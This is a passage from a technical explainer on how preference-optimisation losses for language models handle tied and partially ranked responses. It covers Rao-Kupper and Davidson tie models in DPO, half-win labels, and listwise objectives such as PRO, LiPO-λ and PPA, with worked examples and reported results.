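The Rao-Kupper figure is 6/7 − 3/5, and the half-win figure is 2/3 − 1/2. Plain DPO has no such pull. If someone labels a as the winner of this tied pair, DPO widens the margin with a force of 0.333. If they label b as the winner, DPO narrows the margin with a force of 0.667 and keeps pushing it below zero.

The gradient also explains why ties restrain a policy. At the start of DPO training the policy is a copy of the reference, so all scores and margins are zero and a correctly labelled tie has no effect. A dataset made up only of ties would therefore leave a DPO-RK or DPO-D policy unchanged. Once clear pairs have moved the policy, ties push the margins of tied pairs back toward zero, and the push is stronger for larger margins.

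DPO-D and DPO-RK also change the updates from clear preferences. When a is preferred to b, the correction has a weight of 0.333 in plain DPO, 0.414 in DPO-D and 0.600 in DPO-RK. The DPO-RK weight is highest because a margin of 0.693 is not a comfortable win under its threshold model. Part of any difference between these methods and DPO may therefore come from the clear pairs.

### Results in translation, summarisation and mathematics

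Chen and colleagues trained each method at several values of $\beta$, using the same datasets as in their plain DPO experiments. They plotted task performance against KL divergence because a policy can often improve its performance by moving further from the reference. DPO-RK and DPO-D with ties performed about as well as DPO without ties at a smaller KL divergence, and better at an equal divergence. The two methods performed similarly.

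The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise a tie. They built clear and tied pairs as before, using Chinese-to-English translations from an earlier test set, and classified each pair by its margin. These are the results at $\beta$ = 0.1.

| Training | Classification rule | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
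| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Under the Rao-Kupper rule, most of the improvement on tied pairs comes from adding ties to the training data. Adding them to plain DPO raised the share of ties it recognised by 29 percentage points, and replacing the loss added another 10. But training plain DPO on ties also made it much worse on clear pairs, so the main benefit of the new losses is a better balance between the two.

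A classifier that picks the most likely of the three verdicts calls a pair tied when the margin is below 0.85 under the Rao-Kupper rule with $\nu$ = 3, and below 1.39 under the Davidson rule with $\nu$ = 1. Davidson's wider tie range helps explain why the same DPO models correctly classify more ties but fewer clear pairs under that rule.

On held-out tied pairs, the standard deviation of the margins was 1.3 for DPO-RK, 2.0 for DPO-D and 13.2 for DPO trained without ties. We would expect this order from their gradients. Adding ties to the training data for plain DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, but it also reduced the average margin on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4. That average was 4.6 for DPO-D and 2.9 for DPO-RK.

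These accuracies only measure how well a model has learned what an automatic metric treats as close, because that metric defined the ties in both the training and the test data. A human judge might count different pairs as ties.

The revised version, published at NeurIPS in 2025, adds a test of mathematical reasoning and another of translation. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This small Alibaba model scores 70.9 per cent before preference training. When all eight answers were correct, they used a random pair as a tie. They report better results than DPO and attribute them to "higher preservation of correctness".

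This explanation fits the gradient. Problems that the model always solves produce no clear pairs, so plain DPO never trains on them, and training on harder problems can make the model's answers to them worse. Including ties on the easy problems reduces some of that drift but can't prevent all of it, because a tie constrains only the margin. Two correct answers can both lose probability to a wrong one while the margin between them stays at zero.

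### Guo and colleagues' three-way objective

Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, has the same form as DPO-RK, with a threshold of $\alpha$ = 0.5. This is equivalent to $\nu$ = 1.65, which means two equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, they trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with each method and graded the models' conversation on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4.

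| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. Yet Mistral scored best when the training data contained no ties, and its score fell with each increase in their share. The results were similar on the six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Mistral's average with TODO barely changed, from 71.0 without ties to 71.2 when a fifth of the data was tied, while plain DPO without ties scored 66.2.

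When the data contains no ties, TODO's tie term is never used. The only difference from DPO is then the threshold in $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$, which gives clear pairs a larger correction. This loss is the same as an existing one, ODPO (DPO with an offset), with the same offset for every pair. So TODO's largest advantage in these experiments cannot be due to learning from ties.

The case for training on ties is stronger in a second comparison, in which Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on human votes from a chat arena, once without ties and once with 17 per cent ties. Adding ties raised TODO's accuracy at ranking clear pairs from 76.8 to 78.5 per cent and lowered DPO's from 77.5 to 76.3. On UltraFeedback, where ties are equal GPT-4 scores, TODO's accuracy fell from 77.2 to 76.4 per cent when a fifth of the pairs were ties. Ties from human voters may be more informative than weighted scores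 that happen to be equal. But the UltraFeedback difference is 12 pairs out of 1,500, and when trained on the arena votes without ties, DPO scored 5.94 on MT-Bench and TODO 5.85, which reverses the earlier ranking.

None of this tests whether TODO recognises ties, because every test pair has a winner. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the winner the highest probability of the three verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, a tie is never the most likely verdict. Even for two equal responses, the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to a tie and 0.38 to a win for each response. A tie becomes the most likely verdict for equal responses only when $\nu$ is above 2.

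### The rival view: half a win each

Developers may not need a new probability model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) keeps Bradley-Terry and changes the label. A win for the first response has the label $z$ = 1, a loss has 0 and a tie has one half, and the loss is

$$-z \log \sigma(m) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-m).$$

The same formula can use a graded verdict such as "slightly better" by giving it a label between one half and one. This is justified even when individual judges give coarse verdicts, as long as the mean label over many judges equals the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(m)$.

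The paper also varied the share of tied pairs. A reward model trained on tied pairs alone failed, while a mixture of tied and clear pairs helped. Ties alone fail because, when every label is one half, the model can minimise the loss by giving every response the same score, which leaves it unable to rank them. Clear pairs must teach the model which response is better, and the ties then limit how far apart the scores go.

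Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a coin when they see a tie but must pick a winner. Under these assumptions, fitting Bradley-Terry to the resulting labels underestimates every margin. Half labels have the same average effect as coin tosses over many judges, so they shrink the margins just as much.

In the running example, a beats b with probability 0.400 and ties with probability 0.457, so counting each tie as half a win gives an average label of 0.629. Under Bradley-Terry, that label implies a margin of 0.526, but the true margin is 0.693. For a against d, the margin shrinks from 1.386 to 1.084. At $\nu$ = 3, the margin can shrink by at most 0.511. An error of this size would be noticeable, because Liu and colleagues cite earlier measurements on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, in which 83.6 per cent of pairs had an average margin between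 −0.6 and 2.94. They propose a correction to the loss that removes the bias from forced-choice data.

If judges follow Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties biases the fitted margin in the other direction. Among the votes with a winner, a leads b by 2.8 to 1, a margin of 1.030. The result is quite different under Davidson's model, as shown in this table of the fitted margin between a and b, which assumes enough judgements to estimate each proportion exactly.

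| How judges produce ties | True margin | Ties discarded | Ties as half a win each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu$ = 3 | 0.693 | 1.030 | 0.526 |
| Davidson, $\nu$ = 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 |

If judges follow Davidson's model, discarding ties wastes data but leaves the margin unbiased. Half labels then give exactly half of the true margin for every pair, so they preserve the order of the responses and the relative size of the gaps. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, half labels shrink some margins proportionally more than others. The shrunken margins from a to b and from b to d are 0.526 each, which add up to 1.052, but the shrunken margin from a to d is 1.084. No set of scores matches all three margins, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

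The choice between half labels and a tie model therefore depends on how judges behave, which experiments have not yet settled. Liu and colleagues found that their tie model consistently outperformed Bradley-Terry on data with ties, but they used tie labels from open-source language models because they had no suitable human data.

The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a simpler version of the half-label idea. It keeps the loss unchanged and adds each tie to the dataset as an ordinary preference, either once with a randomly chosen winner or twice, once in each direction. A random winner gives the same average gradient as a half label, 0.167 for a and b. Adding both directions doubles the gradient to 0.333, which the Rao-Kupper gradient also approaches as $\nu$ falls to 1.

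The post aims to stop a model from learning spurious features, which accompany the winning responses in the training data without making them better. Suppose that a reward model scores a response as $u$ times its accuracy plus $v$ times its length, and that the winners in the clear pairs happen to be longer. Clear pairs then push up both weights. In a tied pair with equal accuracy and different lengths, the accuracy terms cancel, so balanced labels push $v$ towards 0 and leave $u$ unchanged. The post proves a result of this kind, in which the effect grows with the share of ties, and argues that near-ties work almost as well as exact ones.

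Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since plain DPO got worse when they added ties. But each of their tied pairs had a single label, and they tested on the same kind of task. Balanced labels might still help on prompts where longer responses aren't better. Their experiments also partly support the post, because plain DPO with ties gave much smaller margins to unseen tied pairs.

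### Choosing the tie parameter

Rao-Kupper and Davidson both need a value for $\nu$, which researchers have mostly set by hand. Chen and colleagues chose values at which equal responses tie half the time. Guo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 and found that performance changed little between 0.1 and 0.8. Over that range, the chance that two equal responses tie rises from 5 to 38 per cent, so the trained policy doesn't seem to depend much on whether the model matches the judges' actual rate of ties.

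The data does provide a lower limit on the tie parameter $\nu$. In both models ties are most likely between equal responses, so the overall share of ties can't exceed the chance that two equal responses tie. Among unrelated models in Chatbot Arena in 2023 and 2024, 35 per cent of votes were ties, so Rao and Kupper's $\nu$ must be at least 2.08 and Davidson's at least 0.54. For UltraFeedback, with 17 per cent ties, the Rao-Kupper minimum is 1.41. The true values are higher, because most pairs in a dataset are unequal.

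Learning $\nu$ along with the policy by maximising the likelihood of the data can go wrong when each pair has only one label. A flexible policy could give every tied pair a margin of zero and every clear pair a very large one, and the likelihood would then keep rising as $\nu$ grew too. Estimating $\nu$ on pairs held out from training is safer.

Guo and colleagues suggest combining their tie term with ODPO, so that each pair has its own threshold based on the gap between the two responses' quality scores. This needs some modification, because two responses with equal scores would have a threshold of zero, and the model would then give a tie zero probability. The loss would be infinite on exactly the pairs that the tie term is meant for.

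In DPO, the effect of $\nu$ also depends on $\beta$, because the threshold applies to the score, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio. At $\nu$ = 3, the policy reaches the threshold when it has changed the relative probability of two responses by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 at $\beta$ = 1 but 59,049 at $\beta$ = 0.1. The relative probability of long responses can easily drift by a factor of 3, because small changes accumulate over hundreds of tokens. This may be one reason why DPO-RK recognised 71.7 per cent of tied pairs at $\beta$ = 0.1 but only 43.5 per cent at $\beta$ = 1, while its accuracy on clear pairs hardly changed. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that heavy regularisation makes it harder to learn to rank.

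Using a single value of $\nu$ also assumes that the chance of a tie depends only on the margin. But Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tie more often than unrelated ones, even when their scores are about equally close. Letting $\nu$ vary with the similarity of the two texts would fit such votes better, though it would require estimating another quantity.

### When the "tie" was really an incomparable pair

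All of these methods pull the margin of a tied pair towards zero, which is appropriate only if the judges found the responses close. Of the three programs from earlier, P beats Q, and R is incomparable with both because it passes a test that they fail. Suppose a developer records R as tied with P and with Q, and trains a reward model on one copy of each verdict.

With Rao-Kupper at $\nu$ = 3, the loss is lowest when P is 1.80 above Q and R is exactly halfway between them. The gap is 1.51 with half labels and 3.02 with Davidson at $\nu$ = 1, and R is again in the middle. The tests gave no reason to place R there. It might be the best of the three if the test that only it passes is the important one, or the worst if that test is trivial. The false ties also hold P and Q closer together than the preference for P over Q alone would put them.

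The damage is smaller in DPO, where a zero margin means that the relative probability of two responses stays the same as in the reference policy. When each response is better in some respects, keeping that relative probability may be a reasonable default. In one Chinese-to-English test from their revised experiments, Chen and colleagues defined tied pairs as translations that different quality metrics ranked in opposite orders, which makes the translations incomparable rather than equal. They compared each method's best result over five values of $\beta$, and with these pairs in the training data, DPO-RK and DPO-D did better than plain DPO on every metric.

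However, labeling an incomparable pair as a tie has a different effect from leaving it out. If a developer leaves the pair out, the policy can still apply what it learns elsewhere, and what it learns about accuracy from other prompts may rightly move R above P. A tie label resists that change. Pairs that nobody compared have no verdict to fit, so a developer who knows which pairs those are should leave them out of the tie loss.

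## What do listwise objectives learn from a ranking?

A pairwise loss uses one comparison at a time, so an error at the top of a ranking counts as much as an error at the bottom. Search engines had the same problem, because people read the first few results and ignore most of the rest. Swapping the first result with the tenth does far more harm than swapping the ninth with the tenth. Researchers in *learning to rank*, the field that trains such systems, designed losses that depend on each document's place in the whole list.

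*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The prompt replaces the query, the responses replace the documents, and the DPO score replaces the relevance score. Lists also take little work to collect, because a labeller reads the prompt once for several responses and a server can sample many responses to one prompt efficiently.

Developers could train each response's score to match a quality label, without comparing responses. When Liu and colleagues tried this on summaries with a squared-error loss, the trained model beat the dataset's own summaries 49 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for pairwise DPO. One likely reason is that the labels ran from 0 to 1. A positive DPO score means that the policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy does, so this loss raised the probability of bad responses as well as good ones.

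### PRO: the probability of the whole ranking

The most direct listwise objective maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the recorded ranking. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, PRO, on this objective.

Unlike listwise DPO, PRO scores a response by the policy's average log-probability per token, with no reference policy, and adds an ordinary supervised loss on the top response. The supervised loss keeps the text fluent. Its weight is $0.05(K-1)^2$ for a list of $K$ responses, so it rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a list of five.

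Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had compared two responses to each prompt. They then added responses from other models and had a reward model rank each longer list. A different reward model graded the results from 0 to 100.

| Training lists | Supervised, best response only | RLHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 48.93 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
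| Three responses, one from Alpaca-7B | 57.66 | 57.28 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Three responses, one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 58.65 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest on two of the three datasets. But its lead on the original pairs can't come from listwise training, because the Plackett-Luce model is the same as Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses. That lead must come from the different score, the supervised term or the temperatures described below.

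Song and colleagues tested how much the lower part of the ranking contributes by keeping only the first Plackett-Luce factor, in which the best response beats all the others. The grade fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the lists with Alpaca responses and from 67.97 to 67.75 on those with ChatGPT responses. So in lists of three, nearly all of the benefit came from knowing which response was best.

Longer lists generally helped, and variety seemed to matter as well as quality. With lists of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* also uses the Plackett-Luce loss to train image generators.

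### What a strict list does to a tie

The Plackett-Luce loss requires a strict order, so a developer with tied responses must put one of them first. Suppose the running example enters the dataset as a, b, c, d, although the judges called b and c equal. With strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1, we can compute the gradient on each score one stage at a time. A training step moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it.

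When the model picks a from all four responses, b and c each have a chance of 2/9, and each receives a gradient of +0.222 for losing. When it then picks b from the remaining three, b had a chance of only 2/5, so it receives −0.600, while c receives +0.400. When it finally picks c over d, c receives −0.333. The totals are

$$b:\; 0.222 - 0.600 = -0.378, \qquad c:\; 0.222 + 0.400 - 0.333 = +0.289.$$

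This false push separates the gradients of b and c by 0.667, more than half the difference of 1.200 between a and d, the best and worst responses. If the dataset contains only this order, the loss keeps falling as b moves further ahead of c. If half the copies list c first, b and c each get an average gradient of −0.044 and stay level.

Ties like this are common in practice. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare PRO's responses with the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, and the annotators declared a tie in 56 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4, which gave each response a numerical score, produced ties in only 4 per cent. A ranking made from numerical scores can therefore contain far fewer ties than people would report.

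PRO partly remedies this by multiplying the score of each losing response, in every stage, by the gap between its reward and the winner's. (The paper describes this as dividing by a temperature equal to one over the gap.) A response that is only slightly worse than the winner is then pushed down only slightly. If b and c have the same reward, the gap is zero and c's term becomes a constant, so the stage that b wins no longer lowers c's score. But it still raises b's score, so the two are not treated quite equally.

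The temperatures made little difference when PRO also used its supervised term. On the lists with ChatGPT responses, the grade was slightly higher without temperatures, at 68.40. But when Song and colleagues removed the supervised term, the grade on those lists was 67.84 with temperatures and 43.16 without. They conclude that some lower-ranked responses are nearly as good as the winner and that penalising them heavily confuses training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the temperatures also rescale every other penalty in the loss, which may explain some of the benefit.

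### LiPO-λ: weighting pairs by what a swap would cost

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, goes back to pairs but gives each pair a weight that depends on the rest of the list. The weight comes from *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), a standard measure of how good a ranking is:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{\log_2(1+p_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the quality label of response $i$, between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is its place when the responses are sorted by the model's current scores. First place has a weight of 1, second 0.631, third 0.5 and fourth 0.431, so DCG is highest when the best responses come first.

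The *lambda weight* of a pair is the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_j)}\right|$$

LiPO-λ multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by this weight and sums the results over all pairs with different labels. The weights change during training because they depend on each response's place when ranked by the model's own scores.

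To apply this to the running example, we need labels. Liu and colleagues use a response's average chance of beating the responses in its list, counting itself as one half. If a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half, the judges' verdicts give labels of 0.875 for a, 0.5 for b and c, and 0.125 for d. The gains are then 0.834, 0.414, 0.414 and 0.091. The weight of the pair a and d is

$$(0.834 - 0.091) \times (1 - 0.431) = 0.423.$$

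The pair c and d has a weight of only 0.022, because their gains are closer and they occupy the bottom two places. The pair b and c has a weight of zero, because swapping two responses with the same label doesn't change DCG.

Label-based weights depend on how far apart two responses' labels are, so ties get zero weight and near-ties get very little. This is their main advantage over the likelihood of a permutation. Liu and colleagues compare a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce loss treats the two lists identically, but the lambda weight for the pair of top and bottom responses is about fifty times larger in the first.

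The tie is still not perfectly safe, as we can see from the gradients on all four scores.

| Objective | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, order a, b, c, d | −0.556 | −0.378 | +0.289 | +0.644 |
| DPO on the five pairs with a winner | −0.867 | 0 | 0 | +0.867 |
| LiPO-λ, with b sorted ahead of c | −0.206 | +0.030 | +0.062 | +0.114 |

LiPO-λ lowers c about twice as fast as b, although their labels are equal. The sort has to put one of them second and the other third, which changes the weights of their comparisons with a and d. This push between b and c is about a tenth of the push between a and d, compared with more than half under Plackett-Luce. Developers could remove the push between b and c by giving responses with equal labels the average of their places.

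Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from T5-large, a 770-million-parameter Google model, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare every pair. The table gives the trained models' win rates against each dataset's target responses, as judged by that reward model and by PaLM 2, a larger Google model.

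| Objective | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

LiPO-λ came first in every column, but the reward model's scores deserve less weight because the same model had labelled the training data. In PaLM 2's evaluation of summaries, the differences between methods are within the margin of error, about one point either way for each figure. Human raters provide the clearest independent support, choosing LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for DPO and 16 per cent for Plackett-Luce. In dialogue the figures were 27, 20 and 20 per cent, and in the remaining third of cases no response was the clear winner.

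Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO on all pairs, so using the whole list does not guarantee an improvement. Another listwise loss, a softmax that spreads probability over the responses in proportion to their labels, won only 75 per cent of summary comparisons, as scored by the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that this loss works best when most labels are zero, as with clicks on search results. These results don't count against PRO itself, because the Plackett-Luce baseline has neither PRO's supervised term nor its temperatures, although their tables also label it as PRO.

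Two further experiments support using the lambda weights. Only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer, and replacing either part of the lambda weight with a constant made the results worse. LiPO-λ also still beat DPO by about one point when the policy had 11 billion parameters.

A model supplied the rankings in all of these experiments. Liu and colleagues also ran one test with human rankings, using 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, with three ranked responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons, DPO 25.5 per cent and Plackett-Luce 23.5 per cent. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

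### Permutative Preference Alignment and smooth NDCG

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to set weights, but a model can also be trained on the measure itself. *Normalised DCG* (NDCG) divides DCG by its highest possible value for the list, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In the running example, the highest DCG is 1.341. Swapping a with d lowers NDCG to 0.684, while swapping b with c leaves it at 1.

NDCG can't serve as a loss directly because it changes only when two responses swap places. Between swaps its gradient is zero, and training has no direction to follow. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, get around this with an existing approximation called NeuralNDCG. Their method, PPA, replaces the strict order with a table that gives each response a chance of being in each place. For place $i$ in a list of $K$ responses, the chance of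 response $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_k |s_j - s_k|}{t}\right),$$

where the temperature $t$ controls how sharp the table is. In the running example with $t$ = 1, the chances of coming first are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1/16. That gives a about 50 per cent, b and c 25 per cent each, and d less than 1 per cent.

The chances for each place add up to one, but a response's chances over all four places may not. Here b's chances add up to 1.26 and a's to 0.74, so b would count for too much. PPA corrects this with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the table's rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one. PPA then uses the average gain at each place in the NDCG formula.

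Zhao and colleagues built a dataset with eight responses per prompt, taken from UltraFeedback and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. They labeled the responses with ArmoRM, an open reward model. For each prompt, they kept the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses and chose the other four at random, so every list contains some clear differences.

The first model trained in the paper was Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. An earlier version, Zhao, Wang and Yin's *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), also gives full results for Mistral-7B. The table shows the win rate against the model before preference training, averaged over two reward models and two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

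| Objective | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response against worst | 57.09 | 67.38 |
| DPO, best response against each other response | 58.10 | 79.23 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.68 | 78.25 |
| Hinge loss (stops at a fixed margin), all pairs | 59.69 | 79.28 |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.24 | 79.35 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.84 | 80.71 |
| ApproxNDCG | 58.54 | 77.50 |
| PPA | 60.17 | 80.85 |

PPA has the highest average for both models, but its lead over LiPO-λ on Mistral is only 0.14 points. Using more of the responses made a much bigger difference. On Mistral, DPO gained almost 12 points when the best response was compared with all the others instead of only the worst. Among the objectives that use the whole list, the averages differed by little more than 3 points.

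ApproxNDCG, another smooth version of NDCG, did less well than the paper's reported average suggests. The 2025 version lists ApproxNDCG's average win rate on Qwen2-0.5B as 59.33, but the four win rates in the same row average 58.54, which is below LiPO-λ and DPO on all pairs.

When Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature to approximate NDCG more closely, PPA's win rate tended to fall. They suggest that the training lists contain several good responses with similar labels, and that ranking these strictly, as NDCG does, can lower the probability of some good ones. A closer approximation also has more flat regions where the gradient is zero. Sinkhorn scaling, which corrects the table of probabilities, mattered more. Without it, the win rate according to one reward model fell from 64.3 to 57.3 per cent.

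In PPA, two responses with equal scores have equal chances of every place, and if their labels are also equal, the loss is the same whichever one moves ahead. The data therefore creates no false preference between the tied responses b and c. But smoothing can still drive tied responses apart. ApproxNDCG estimates a response's place by counting the responses above it, counting each near-equal one as about half, so b and c both get place 2.5. Their combined place weight is then 1.107, compared with 1.131 if one were second and the other third. The loss is slightly lower when they separate, so a small accidental gap will grow. At the setting in these experiments, this effect fades once the scores differ by about 0.2, whereas under Plackett-Luce the gap can grow without limit.

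*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) smooths the sorting step differently. Its method, DRPO, sorts the scores with a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours that swaps any two in the wrong order. DRPO makes each swap gradual, so two equal scores are half swapped. The resulting table needs no Sinkhorn scaling because each row and column already adds up to one.

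However, DRPO also adds a margin for each step down the ranking, which the policy has to overcome to order the responses correctly. If b and c are consecutive in the data, c counts as one step worse than b, even when their labels are equal. DRPO therefore still relies partly on a strict ranking, which NDCG does not require.

### A loss for uncertain rankings

The robust loss proposed by Wu and colleagues keeps Plackett-Luce but treats the recorded ranking as possibly wrong. An imaginary adversary may take a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the recorded ranking and give it to any other rankings of the same responses. The policy then trains on the worst outcome. Since the adversary does most damage by putting the whole share on the single worst ranking, the loss is

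$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst ranking}).$$

Finding the worst ranking only requires sorting the responses by current score, lowest first. This takes on the order of $K \log K$ steps, and the policy doesn't need to process any response again. In the running example, the worst ranking is d, c, b, a, with a loss of 4.68. The recorded ranking a, b, c, d has a loss of 2.13, so the robust loss at $\rho$ = 0.05 is 2.26.

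Wu and colleagues give near-ties as one reason for this loss, but at first it barely weakens the push to separate b and c, which are tied. At $\rho$ = 0.05, the gradient is −0.369 on b and +0.248 on c, so the gap between the two gradients shrinks only from 0.667 to 0.617. The benefit comes later, because the loss limits how far training can separate them. Suppose the list contains only b and c, with b first. Ordinary Plackett-Luce widens the margin without limit, while the robust loss is lowest when b beats c with probability 0.95, a margin of 2.94, which is still a confident preference between two equal responses.

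To test the loss, Wu and colleagues trained two Alibaba models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and corrupted some of the rankings. In near-tie corruption, they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. In top-rank corruption, they moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well each model's scores reproduced clean rankings, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

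| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho$ = 0.05 | Robust, $\rho$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swap in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie swap in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top response in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top response in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping the closest neighbours in every training ranking lowered the ordinary Plackett-Luce result only from 0.362 to 0.322, but putting the wrong response first lowered it to 0.103. The top of the list matters most because the first Plackett-Luce factor compares one response with all the others. DPO, which used one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, did even worse when the top response was wrong, whereas a model trained with the Plackett-Luce loss could still learn from the order of the rest.

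With $\rho$ = 0.05, the robust loss beat ordinary Plackett-Luce in all eight corrupted conditions across the two models, though most of the gains were small. It was slightly worse on clean data. The more conservative setting, $\rho$ = 0.10, did worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in seven of the eight corrupted conditions.

In a second set of experiments, the policy generated its own responses during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. Moving from two responses per prompt to four did not help by itself. For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that the reward model ranked above the starting model's fell from 67.2 to 65.6 per cent. With four responses and the robust term set to $\rho$ = 0.05, it rose to 71.9 per cent. GPT-4, which was not used in training, judged 28.9 per cent of this model's responses better than the dataset's chosen ones, up from 23.8 per cent without the robust term.

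Most of that improvement appeared without longer lists. With only two responses per prompt and $\rho$ = 0.05, the reward model's figure was already 69.5 per cent and GPT-4's was 27.7. The best value of $\rho$ also varied with the model. For Qwen3-0.6B, 0.02 worked better than 0.05, while for Qwen3-8B with four responses, 0.02 had almost no effect. Developers therefore have to tune $\rho$ for each model, and that value then applies to every list, whether its responses are nearly equal or far apart.

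## Can the exact likelihood of a partial order be computed?

A developer can leave the order of b and c open and add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of both rankings. The same method works for any partial order. If each judge has a complete ranking in mind and the data shows only part of it, the probability of the data is the sum of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of its *linear extensions*, the total orders that agree with every recorded comparison. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives this rule for data such as ratings and purchases.

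The running example has two linear extensions, a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d. Each has probability 16/135, so the total is

$$\frac{16}{135} + \frac{16}{135} = \frac{32}{135} = 0.237,$$

a loss of 1.44. The gradient of this loss is the average of the two rankings' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The weights are equal here, so the gradients of −0.378 and +0.289 that a strict list gave to b and c average out to −0.044 for both. The false push between them disappears, while a and d keep their gradients of −0.556 and +0.644.

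### What the sum leaves out

The exact likelihood treats a tie between b and c as if the judges had never compared them, because both cases give the same two linear extensions and therefore the same loss. If a dataset contains only this tie, the probabilities of the two possible orders sum to 1, so the loss is zero whatever the scores. The tie models described earlier would instead pull the two scores together.

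Maximizing the likelihood still pulls the strengths of the tied responses together somewhat when another response ranks below them. Both b and c must rank above d, and the weaker of the two is more likely to rank below it. If their strengths were 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, the probability of the recorded order would fall from 0.237 to 0.187.

It is right to ignore the gap between incomparable responses. Of the three programs from earlier, P beats Q, and R is incomparable with both. The linear extensions are P, Q, R; P, R, Q; and R, P, Q. Their probabilities add up to P's strength divided by the sum of P's and Q's strengths, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that P beats Q. R's strength has no effect on this result, whereas labelling R as tied with both programs placed it exactly halfway between them.

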